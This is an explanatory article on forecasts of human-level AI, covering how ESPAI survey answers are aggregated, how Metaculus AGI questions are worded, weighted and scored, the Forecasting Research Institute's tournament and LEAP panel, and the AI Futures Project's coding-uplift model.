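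With only two forecasters, the median at each date equals the mean. The two methods give different results once we add a third forecaster, Mona, whose probability is always the middle one, so the median curve is hers. It reaches 50% after about 30 years, while the mean reaches it after about 33. Reporting only the 50% date would hide larger differences at earlier and later dates. The mean gives a 15% chance within ten years, compared with 5% for the median, because Ines's high probability raises the mean. After eighty years, the mean still leaves a 25% chance that nothing has happened, compared with 5% for the median, because Karl's low probability lowers the mean.

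Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data for HLMI, FAOL and four occupations. The median started below the mean and later overtook it, giving a more confident forecast. Both methods have drawbacks. The median protects the result from a few wild answers, but it would give Ines's answer no weight even if she had good evidence. The mean gives some weight to both her answer and Karl's, but it is rather insensitive to the difference between "unlikely" and "almost impossible". If one person answers 10% and another 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second person answers 0.1% instead, which is a far stronger opinion, the mean only falls to about 5%.

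Some statisticians prefer to average odds in a way that takes such strong opinions at face value, which would give 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski could not do this with the ESPAI data, because many researchers had answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer determines the whole average. None of these methods corrects for forecasters whose answers depend on one another.

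### A median date of 2073 from the same answers

Adamczewski's preferred analysis treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question. It pools the answers with equal weight, fits flexible curves and takes the median. The result is a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the one most people quote, even though the analysis used only existing survey answers.

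Most of this delay comes from adding the FAOL answers. Using the median has its clearest effect at high probabilities. The published HLMI forecast, which uses the mean, reaches 80% in 2110. The pooled forecast, which uses the median, reaches 80% in 2103, even though half its weight comes from respondents who expected a much longer wait. With the mean, the FAOL forecast reaches 80% only in 2843, because the researchers who gave FAOL almost no chance keep the average down for centuries.

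The reanalysis shows that reasonable people can take the same answers and publish dates decades apart, but it does not establish 2073 as the corrected answer. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling the two questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that using the median is. Pooling makes sense if the two wordings are equally good attempts to measure one opinion. But if many respondents misread FAOL as a question about adoption, pooling mixes their misreading into the result.

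Adamczewski is much more confident about another recommendation, showing how much individual researchers disagree. In the pooled data, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 25% to 100%. A band covering 95% of respondents would fill almost the whole graph.

Part of this spread comes from pooling people who answered different questions. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. But the spread remains large when everyone answers the same question in the same format. The middle 70% of answers for the chance of HLMI within 20 years ranged from 4% to 75%. On FAOL, one large group of researchers had curves close to zero for 2080 and 2100 and another had curves close to 100%, so an average of around 50% would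 describe very few of them.

### What a repeat of the survey can test

A survey's headline date can be thought of as a sum:

headline date = considered opinion + effect of wording + effect of processing + sampling error

Sampling error comes from chance differences in who is in the sample. ESPAI's sample grew almost fourfold between 2022 and 2023, which cut this error roughly in half. The extra respondents did not change the effects of wording and processing, because they answered the same questions and the team combined their answers in the same way.

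The HLMI dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys were 2061 and 2060. This agreement is good evidence that neither sample was a fluke. But almost all the questions were identical in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the agreement is no evidence that researchers would have said 2060 if asked in some other way. If both rounds had used only fixed years, both dates would have been later, and they might have agreed just as well.

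In the 2023 survey, changing the question moved the forecasts more than changing the respondents did. Grace and colleagues report that the HLMI dates of respondents from the old and new venues differed by only about three months. Asking for probabilities instead of years changed the date by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks changed it by 69. Respondents' backgrounds still mattered, since researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI eleven years sooner than the rest. Even so, surveying more researchers with the same questionnaire would mostly reduce the part of the error that is already small.

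AI Impacts has a good reason for not changing its questions. If the wording makes every forecast ten years too late, it does so in both rounds, and the difference between the rounds is still right. The thirteen-year fall in the forecast date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is therefore more trustworthy than either of the dates themselves. But keeping the questions the same also preserves mistakes. Because of an error in an earlier round, the HLMI question uses a 40-year period where the other timing questions use 50, and the team kept it for consistency.

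Changing the wording between surveys makes their forecasts hard to compare. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang and colleagues asked their 2019 respondents when machines could collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks, an easier target than Grace's "every task". The combined forecast gave even odds by 2060, only a year earlier than the 2016 survey's date for Grace's target. The small gap could mean that the 2019 researchers expected slower progress than those of 2016, or that the two wordings affected people differently. The researchers who took part in both surveys are a better guide, because they forecast Grace's original target each time. Their date moved fourteen years later, but Zhang's team could match the answers of only 49 people, and the change was not statistically significant. To separate the effect of wording from a change of mind, a survey has to give each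 wording to a randomly chosen half of the same sample, as ESPAI does when it asks some respondents for years and others for probabilities.

Answers to a survey that uses only one question format also depend on that format, but the results don't reveal the effect. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, the format that produces earlier dates in ESPAI. Their date of 2040 is therefore more comparable with the answers from the half of the ESPAI sample that gave years than with the published combined forecast, although the two surveys' definitions also differ.

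A standing panel can repeat a flaw in the same way. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (November 2025) criticized how the institute had reported one result from the panel, known as LEAP. The institute had announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best description of events. A panelist who was sure that progress would be fast but fall just short of the "rapid" scenario might still expect a quarter of the panel to choose that scenario, and would then have answered 25% without believing that rapid progress had a 25% chance. The institute revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Getting 23% again from the same panel and question would have made the result look more reliable, but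 the figure would still not have been a probability of rapid progress.

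## What has Metaculus predicted, and what does its question ask?

Metaculus has kept two questions about general AI open since 2020. Its users' forecasts form a continuous record, whereas surveys are taken only every year or so. In late 2026, the community prediction was a 50% chance of a "general AI" by April 2030. A little earlier, it was a 50% chance of a "weakly general AI" by September 2027. Each target is a single computer system that passes four tests, none of which requires it to hold a job or cost less than a human worker.

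### The tests behind the dates

The older question is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), by the user Anthony. An early version of its text survives in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). It describes all four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person:

- The system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a human by conversing with both. The standard is the one for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest.
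- It must score at least 90% on a Winograd test. This consists of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where it takes common sense to work out what "it" refers to.
- It must match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
- It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

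Seven months later another user, Matthew Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, set harder tests, which only "some humans" need be able to pass:

- The Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and audio, and the judges are told to ask difficult questions and try to unmask the machine.
- The system must be able to control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions.
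- It must average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects.
- It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with only one attempt at each.

Both questions require a "unified" system, which rules out four specialised programs bundled together. For example, the system should be able to explain its answer to an exam question or describe what it is doing while it builds the car. A public demonstration would settle either question, as would a credible statement from the developers that their system can pass. For the general AI question, a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can also decide by majority vote.

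Metaculus has loosened one of the tests since 2020. The older wording, which still appears in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, required an average of 90% on MMLU and at least 75% in every subject. By March 2026, only the 90% average remained, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. Forecasts from before and after the change therefore have slightly different targets. The change probably had little effect on the forecast dates, because MMLU was never likely to be the last test that AI passed.

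AI had met the standards of the written exams by late 2026. Leading models have averaged more than 90% on MMLU since 2024 and have also reached 90% on Winograd-style tests. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, where 600 was the 75th percentile in 2016. The question's early wording also required that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which is hard to check for a model trained on much of the internet. The programming test, APPS, is probably within reach too. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, by Wiblin, reported in July 2026 that the best models often complete software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. But developers now mostly publish results on harder benchmarks than APPS.

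Someone has to stage the other tests. Judges have mistaken language models for people in short typed conversations, but no machine appears to have passed a two-hour adversarial test. Nobody appears to have shown a robot building the Ferrari from written instructions, or a general-purpose model exploring all 24 rooms within the time limit, and an AI company would gain little from either demonstration.

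Since one system has to pass everything, the slowest test sets the date:

date of general AI = latest of (Turing test, model car, MMLU, APPS)

If AI can't assemble the model car until 2032, tripling its programming ability in 2027 won't make the question resolve any sooner, unless better software also speeds up robotics.

### How 1,900 forecasts become one date

Metaculus keeps each user's most recent forecast and numbers these forecasts from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest. It then gives each one a weight:

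weight of forecast n ∝ e^√n

For a question about a date, the site uses these weights to blend users' probability curves into one and displays the median of the blended curve. When a question has many forecasters, the weights heavily favour recent forecasts. If all 1,900 forecasters on the general AI question still have a standing forecast, the newest 100 forecasts carry about 70% of the weight and the newest 200 about 91%. The 500th-oldest counts for less than a billionth as much as the newest. This lets the community prediction respond quickly to news, but it also means that most of the 1,900 forecasters listed beside the date have almost no effect on it.

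Nearly all of the forecasters could see the community prediction before they made their own. Metaculus normally takes a "spot" score when it reveals the community prediction, which it set for two days after each question opened. Few people had probably forecast by then, since the weakly general AI question had only about 20 forecasters in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. In the discussion below *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard*, the site's staff say that hiding the prediction at first partly remedies copying, but hiding it for two days in 2020 couldn't prevent copying by people who joined later.

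Metaculus users decide for themselves whether to take part. Unlike ESPAI's organisers, Metaculus has no list of invitees, so nobody can calculate a response rate or say whose opinions are missing. Metaculus describes its community as "often inspired by altruistic causes" and lists AI and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, among its main subjects. One of its two founders, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of technologies such as AI. By default, the site leaves bots out of the community prediction.

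### What a good forecast earns

Metaculus averages a user's score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled closing date. If the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. The weakly general AI question opened in January 2020 and is scheduled to close in January 2200. If a system passed its tests in September 2027, the question would have run for about 4% of its 180 years. The site's Baseline score, which compares a forecast with pure chance, can reach 183 on a question about a date. A user who had held a perfect forecast since the first day would then receive fewer than eight points, and one who joined with a perfect forecast in January 2027 would receive less than one.

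Counting the unused time as zero makes honest forecasts score best on average. Metaculus gives the example of a question about whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end. If the site ignored the unused time, users could raise their scores by entering nearly 100% early on, when "yes" was the only possible result, and a lower figure later.

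On a question scheduled to last 180 years, however, the scoring gives forecasters almost no reason to be honest and careful. The main accuracy ranking adds up Baseline scores across many questions, so a user who wants to rank highly would do better to spend an evening on several questions that resolve next month than on the general AI question and its requirement about assembling a model Ferrari. People who forecast general AI must do it mainly because the subject interests them or because others will read the result. Those motives can lead to careful work, but they give forecasters no particular reason to attend to the question's detailed criteria.

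A strong record on other questions doesn't give a user more influence on the predicted date either, because the formula weights each forecast only by how recent it is.

### Six years of dates

The table gives the median date for each question. Where figures are available, the brackets show the dates by which the community gave a 25% and a 75% chance. Sources for 2025 include Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*

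| When users forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | | The Decoder |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Start of 2025 | | July 2031 | Wiblin |
| 22 February 2025 | | April 2030 (October 2026 – April 2038) | Metaculus |
| 5 September 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 – May 2030) | | Metaculus |
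| 13 October 2025 | August 2027 (March 2026 – March 2031) | October 2033 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) | Metaculus |
| January 2026 | | November 2033 | Wiblin |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 – March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 – June 2041) | Metaculus |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) | Metaculus |
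| After 10 November 2026 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |

The largest change came early, when the Metaculus date for general AI moved more than 25 years closer within about a year, from mid-2057 to October 2031. The Decoder suggests that advances in language models were probably the reason. The HLMI date from the survey of AI researchers moved thirteen years closer at around the same time, so both groups seem to have reacted to the same few products, and the Metaculus users reacted more strongly.

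In 2023, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026. That month passed with the question still open. This alone does not make the forecast bad, since a median date should pass without the event about half the time. But from September 2025 to June 2026, the expected wait grew from about 19 months to 24.

In February 2025, Metaculus's forecast date for general AI was 4 April 2030. It later moved to late 2033, then came back to 15 April 2030 by the second half of November 2026 or soon after. The first and last dates are only 11 days apart, but the expected wait fell from just over five years to less than three and a half.

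### Why the date moved later in 2025

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that AI had advanced faster than almost everyone expected. Yet between February and October 2025, Metaculus users pushed back their forecast for the arrival of general AI by more than three years.

Part of the delay came from time passing without general AI arriving, as with Vera's median. In February 2025 the community gave a 25% chance of general AI by October 2026. If it had spread that 25% evenly over the intervening months, about ten percentage points would have fallen before the end of October 2025. On a straight-line estimate, moving those ten points to later years would by itself shift the median from April 2030 to about December 2031. The actual median on 30 October was June 2033, so the passing of time explains about half of the delay. It probably explains less,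 because users are unlikely to have put as much probability on the first few months as on later ones.

Changed beliefs probably explain much of the rest. Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how opinion in the AI world changed during the year. In late 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers trained them on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier work. By late 2025 the models were much better at mathematics but still could not reliably book a flight.

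Wiblin also reports that more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement seemed to come from giving them more time to think. A developer can increase thinking time from zero to one minute using little extra computing power, but the world did not have enough chips to increase it from one minute to a hundred for ordinary use. On this view, much of the recent progress was a one-off gain, so someone could see AI beat a benchmark forecast in 2025 and still expect slower progress in 2027.

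Wiblin is not very confident in this explanation, and it concerns the mood of the industry, not Metaculus users in particular. Later evidence also weakened part of it. In July 2026 he reported an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that the cost of AI on successful tasks had stayed at around 3% of the cost of human labour, even as the tasks grew longer. He concluded that thinking time was a weaker constraint than he had believed. If Metaculus users had moved their dates later for the same reason, some of that delay was based on a misreading of the evidence.

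A forecaster can also be impressed by a year's progress and still move the date later. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) is an example, although it forecasts the full automation of AI research. Its author had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite possible, and lowered the chance of full automation before 2028 when progress was merely fast. The results also gave some reason to raise the chance of automation by 2033, because they made a rapid trend look more dependable, but the author did not think this outweighed the lack of faster progress.

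Other forecasters doubt that benchmarks measure the distance to human-level AI at all. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* identifies this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Someone with Erdil's view could predict every benchmark score correctly and still expect human-level AI to be decades away. But Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, which suggests that many forecasters connect the two.

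Good news had so little effect because the criteria are strict. A record score in mathematics does not show that a robot can assemble a model car, and users had probably long assumed that AI would pass the exams. But the criteria did not become harder during 2025, so they do not explain why the date moved later. That would have required users to learn something discouraging about the robot or the Turing test, or to notice requirements they had previously overlooked.

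The general AI question also gained forecasters, from 1,499 in February 2025 to about 1,800 by October. Because the formula favours recent forecasts, the roughly 300 newcomers could have moved the date a long way without anyone changing their mind. If none of the earlier forecasters had updated, the newcomers would have had about 98% of the weight. Many earlier forecasters surely did update, but the published date does not show how many. A fair test of whether people changed their minds would follow the same forecasters through the year.

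Some individual forecasters changed their minds. Redwood Research's author lowered the estimated chance of early automation, and Wiblin reports that the people behind *AI 2027* moved their own dates one to two years later after correcting an omission in their model. Newcomers are therefore unlikely to account for the whole Metaculus shift. The passage of time, changes of opinion and changes in who was forecasting all pushed the predicted date later, but we can't tell from the public figures exactly how much each contributed.

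### Do users forecast the tests or the idea of AGI?

The term "general AI" suggests broader abilities than scoring well on an exam and assembling a model car, which are among the question's criteria. Some readers of the forecast therefore suspect that many users are predicting when AGI as newspapers describe it will arrive, not when the criteria will be met. If they are right, the detailed criteria make the forecast look more precise than it is.

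The site's pages lend this some support. Users can propose "key factors" that would bring the event forward or delay it, and vote on them. In March 2026 a Chinese war with Taiwan had 84 votes and strong American regulation of AI companies had 52. Other factors included a collapse in AI funding and delays in connecting data centres to the power grid. None of the leading factors mentioned the Turing test, the Ferrari, MMLU or APPS, and the same was true in November. This is weak evidence, because a war that cut off the supply of chips would delay AI under almost any definition. Also, only a small fraction of the forecasters voted, and not all of them were serious (one factor on the weakly general AI question was an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna).

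A more serious doubt comes from another Metaculus question, about how many months will pass between a weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In the second half of 2026 the median forecast was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the forecast date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030 for superintelligence. But at that time users did not expect a general AI, which must be able to pass an exam and build a toy car, until November 2030. Together, the forecasts imply that superintelligence will probably arrive ten months before general AI. In October 2025 the same calculation put superintelligence almost three years before general AI.

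It seems most likely that users answered the questions separately, with a different picture of AI in mind for each. Superintelligence could come first, though, since a superintelligent program might exist before anyone connected it to a suitable robot or organised a two-hour Turing test. Medians also do not add up exactly, and only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence.

The rapid change in 2026 fits this explanation. Wiblin's reasons for expecting AGI sooner included useful software agents and rising AI revenue, neither of which has much to do with assembling small parts. Between June and November, Metaculus users moved their forecast for general AI almost three years earlier. They could have been following the criteria, if they thought better software would soon produce better robots, or reacting to a general sense that AI was moving fast.

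Some forecasters do read the criteria closely. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, one trader bet against *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, citing the *Montezuma's Revenge* and "unified system" requirements. Metaculus compares a question's criteria to a legal contract and says that only the criteria, not the background text, decide the result. But its general AI question still leaves room for judgment. A "sufficiently similar" robot demonstration would count, the site's administrators would decide whether a Turing test was well designed, and the committee could settle the result by vote. A careful user therefore has to forecast how strict these people will be, as well as what AI will do.

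It is hard to tell whether the date would move earlier or later if everyone followed the question's text. A user who thinks of AGI as a machine that can do any job may be forecasting something harder than the tests, and so enter a date that is too late. Someone who thinks of AGI as a brilliant office assistant, and forgets about the robot, would enter one that is too early. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on the market's creator judging that the system which passes isn't really AGI, but there are only seven of them, so the figure reflects little more than a few people's opinions.

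Manifold also has a copy of the general AI question, which resolves by the same criteria. Its traders' forecast has an expected year of 2036, compared with Metaculus's median of 2030. An expected year is an average, so a few very late possibilities can pull it well past the median. For example, a forecaster who gave equal chances to 2029, 2031 and 2048 would have a median of 2031 and an expected year of 2036. The two sites' medians may therefore be much less than six years apart. Even a close match would be weak evidence, since only about two dozen people have traded on the copy, and all of them could look up the Metaculus date before betting.

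## What have expert panels, superforecasters and specialist teams predicted?

Metaculus accepts anyone who signs up. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute has instead chosen its forecasters, paid them and asked them to write down their reasons. Its two large projects produced median dates for human-level AI between 2046 and 2060. A much smaller group, the AI Futures Project, builds its own model of AI progress. In November 2026 it forecast that AI would probably become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

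### Four months of paid argument

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was the first large comparison of superforecasters and AI experts. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and a few of the questions asked when advanced AI would arrive. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first worked alone and then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The two groups also tried to persuade each other. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

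It is hard to pay people for accuracy when the answer may be 80 years away. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for forecasts about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others best scored highest, and participants could also win prizes for good written reasons.

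The hope is that people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers are also good at predicting the future. There is some evidence of this for short-range questions, but none yet for long-range ones. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small group and have often discussed forecasts together, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know one another.

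One timing question asked when a single AI system would first pass four tests: a two-hour adversarial Turing test, an exam across many subjects, the APPS programming problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*. All four resemble tests in the two Metaculus questions, but the tournament left out the model car. The other question asked how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm, by a given year, that AGI exists. Hadshar reports these median answers:

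| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tests: 5% chance by | 2035 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Four tests: 50% chance by | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Four tests: 95% chance by | 2120 | 2097 | 2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

These figures come from small samples. Between 32 and 34 superforecasters gave dates for the four tests, but only nine AI experts did, and only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question. Replacing two or three of the AI experts could have changed their medians substantially.

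After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute asked participants a plainer question, with no reward for accuracy. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world to a comparable degree. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070. Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' 2050 and 2100 answers to the Bostrom question gives about a 42% chance that he would affirm AGI by 2070. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the survey's definition was probably more demanding and 78 superforecasters answered the survey question, compared with about 30 for the Bostrom question. Even so, the superforecasters' figures differed threefold between the two questions, while the experts' figure for Bostrom by 2050 was only about twice the superforecasters'.

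### Why the two groups stayed apart

The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that participants could earn money by persuading others, but that few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months. Their study was mainly about forecasts of catastrophe, but the two groups disagreed most on questions about AI. At the end, their median dates for the four tests were still fourteen years apart.

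Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They think participants more likely looked for evidence to support what they already believed, especially on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They support this explanation with their finding that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

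The teams' written summaries suggest another explanation. Hadshar reports that one team thought its members differed mainly in whether they projected from very recent trends or took a longer view. Those who expected AI soon pointed to the impressive language models of the previous year or two. Others replied that people had been making over-optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. Both sides knew about the models and the failed predictions, so more discussion could not easily settle how much weight to give each.

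The format probably didn't help either. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one participant describes teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and says feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the participant had forgotten the details of the question. Another commenter puts the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

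Because the groups hardly influenced each other, the medians of 2046 and 2060 roughly reflect what each group already believed, rather than a compromise. The results since then give no reason to put extra trust in the superforecasters' later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI's progress on the benchmarks whose forecast dates have passed, and that superforecasters did so by more.

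### Recruiting a standing panel

LEAP, the institute's current panel, replaces the long debate with a questionnaire of five or six questions about once a month. By November 2025, 339 experts had taken part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also answer the questions.

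Murphy and colleagues recruited experts by listing highly cited researchers, contributors to leading AI models, staff of policy institutes and other prominent people. Of the about 4,000 people listed, 280 (about 7%) had completed at least one questionnaire. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each questionnaire and the median superforecaster spent 90, whereas some of ESPAI's respondents finished in about 15 minutes.

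About 28% of the people who joined had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those the institute first planned to invite, and only 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18%. When Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to people with effective altruism ties and more to company employees, the overall results hardly changed. This suggests that the mix of people on the panel had little effect on the results. But it can't show whether the company employees who joined think like those who didn't, because the correction only counts the same few employees more heavily.

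The four kinds of experts gave similar forecasts, despite the common belief that economists doubt AI and company staff overrate it, but experts within each group disagreed a great deal. Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers to most questions, and when they differed, experts usually expected more progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the same pattern in the fourth wave.

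### The panel's date for AGI

In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked about AGI directly. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
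- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition covers far more kinds of work than the Metaculus tests but doesn't require a robot. Its price limit is looser than in ESPAI's questions, where machines have to be cheaper than people. The system must be for sale, so a model that a company keeps for its own use would not count.

Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, while the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Because these dates exclude the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100, the experts' date for even odds overall is later than 2050.

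The superforecasters' date was three years earlier than the experts', whereas in the 2022 tournament it had been fourteen years later. The two projects used different definitions and different groups of experts, so this reversal does not show that superforecasters came round to the experts' view. LEAP provides better evidence of changing opinions on another question, which it asked in both the first and the eighth wave. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 means a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

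The same people answered both times, so this rise can't be the result of new participants joining, as a shift on Metaculus might be. But the rise is in expected impact, not in a forecast date, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The AGI question was new in the eighth wave, so nobody yet knows whether the panel's forecast date for AGI is changing.

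Panelists also forecast AI progress on software tasks using the "time horizon" measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with an 80% success rate by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Both groups therefore expected about twenty years between AI that reliably does a day's programming and a panel majority agreeing that AGI exists.

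### When a panel's opinion decides the answer

A forecast of AGI can be scored only after someone judges whether AGI has arrived. In the 2022 tournament the judge was Bostrom, and in LEAP it is the panel. A LEAP panelist therefore has to predict her colleagues' judgment as well as the technology. If she expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the panel will argue about it for five years, she should answer 2045. She also has to assume that the panel will still exist by then, although the institute has so far committed only to at least three years of surveys.

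The same arrangement lay behind LEAP's misreported 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030, which was a predicted share of the panel and not a probability. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how different these two figures can be. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Her expected share is then:

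0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

LEAP's scoring rule penalises the square of the error, so the forecaster's best answer is 36%. If the rule penalised the absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely share, even though her opinion about AI would be the same.

Few people are likely to do this calculation while answering a survey question that is three and a half pages long. titotal points out that the institute's own report described the question differently in the main text and in a footnote, and that neither description matched what panelists had read. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question. The institute's corrected wording matches the question, but it doesn't show how panelists understood the question when they answered.

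Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended this type of question. He said the institute wants to measure accuracy, and by 2030 people may disagree about whether progress was rapid. In his example, a stubborn panelist named Bob will say "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob to predict his colleagues' answers separates his view from theirs, and researchers can reward him for being right. But a panelist who answers 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think the panel votes at random. titotal would first ask panelists for their own probability, then add a scored question about the panel, so that researchers could still reward accuracy and also see what panelists believe.

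The 2026 AGI question avoids the worst of this problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, not the size of the vote. Its detailed definition should also leave less room for argument than the word "rapid". The 2050 date still reflects a forecast about the panel as well as one about AI, but the forecast about the panel probably adds only a few years.

### Turning coding speed into a date

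LEAP's panelists expect a long wait after AI masters programming, but the AI Futures Project expects that milestone to trigger a series of further advances. The group's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The group's model first estimates when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

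The original model reached this date by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace the engineers, or whether any time horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend will accelerate, which can lead to very different dates.

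Their preferred method now uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the part that grows is the uplift minus 1. If this part doubles at a steady rate, then:

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The doubling applies to the amount by which the uplift exceeds 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the uplift would reach 20 in May 2028.

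The result depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 reported an average of 4. The formula gives a date of about May 2029 if the starting uplift is 1.2, and September 2027 if it is 4. If the doubling time were ten months instead of five, Kokotajlo's date would be 21 months later.

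The full model then covers what happens when AI speeds up AI research. Better software lets a company build more capable AI with the same computing power, and that AI improves the software further. Besides coding, this research requires what the team calls "research taste", the judgment to pick experiments worth running.

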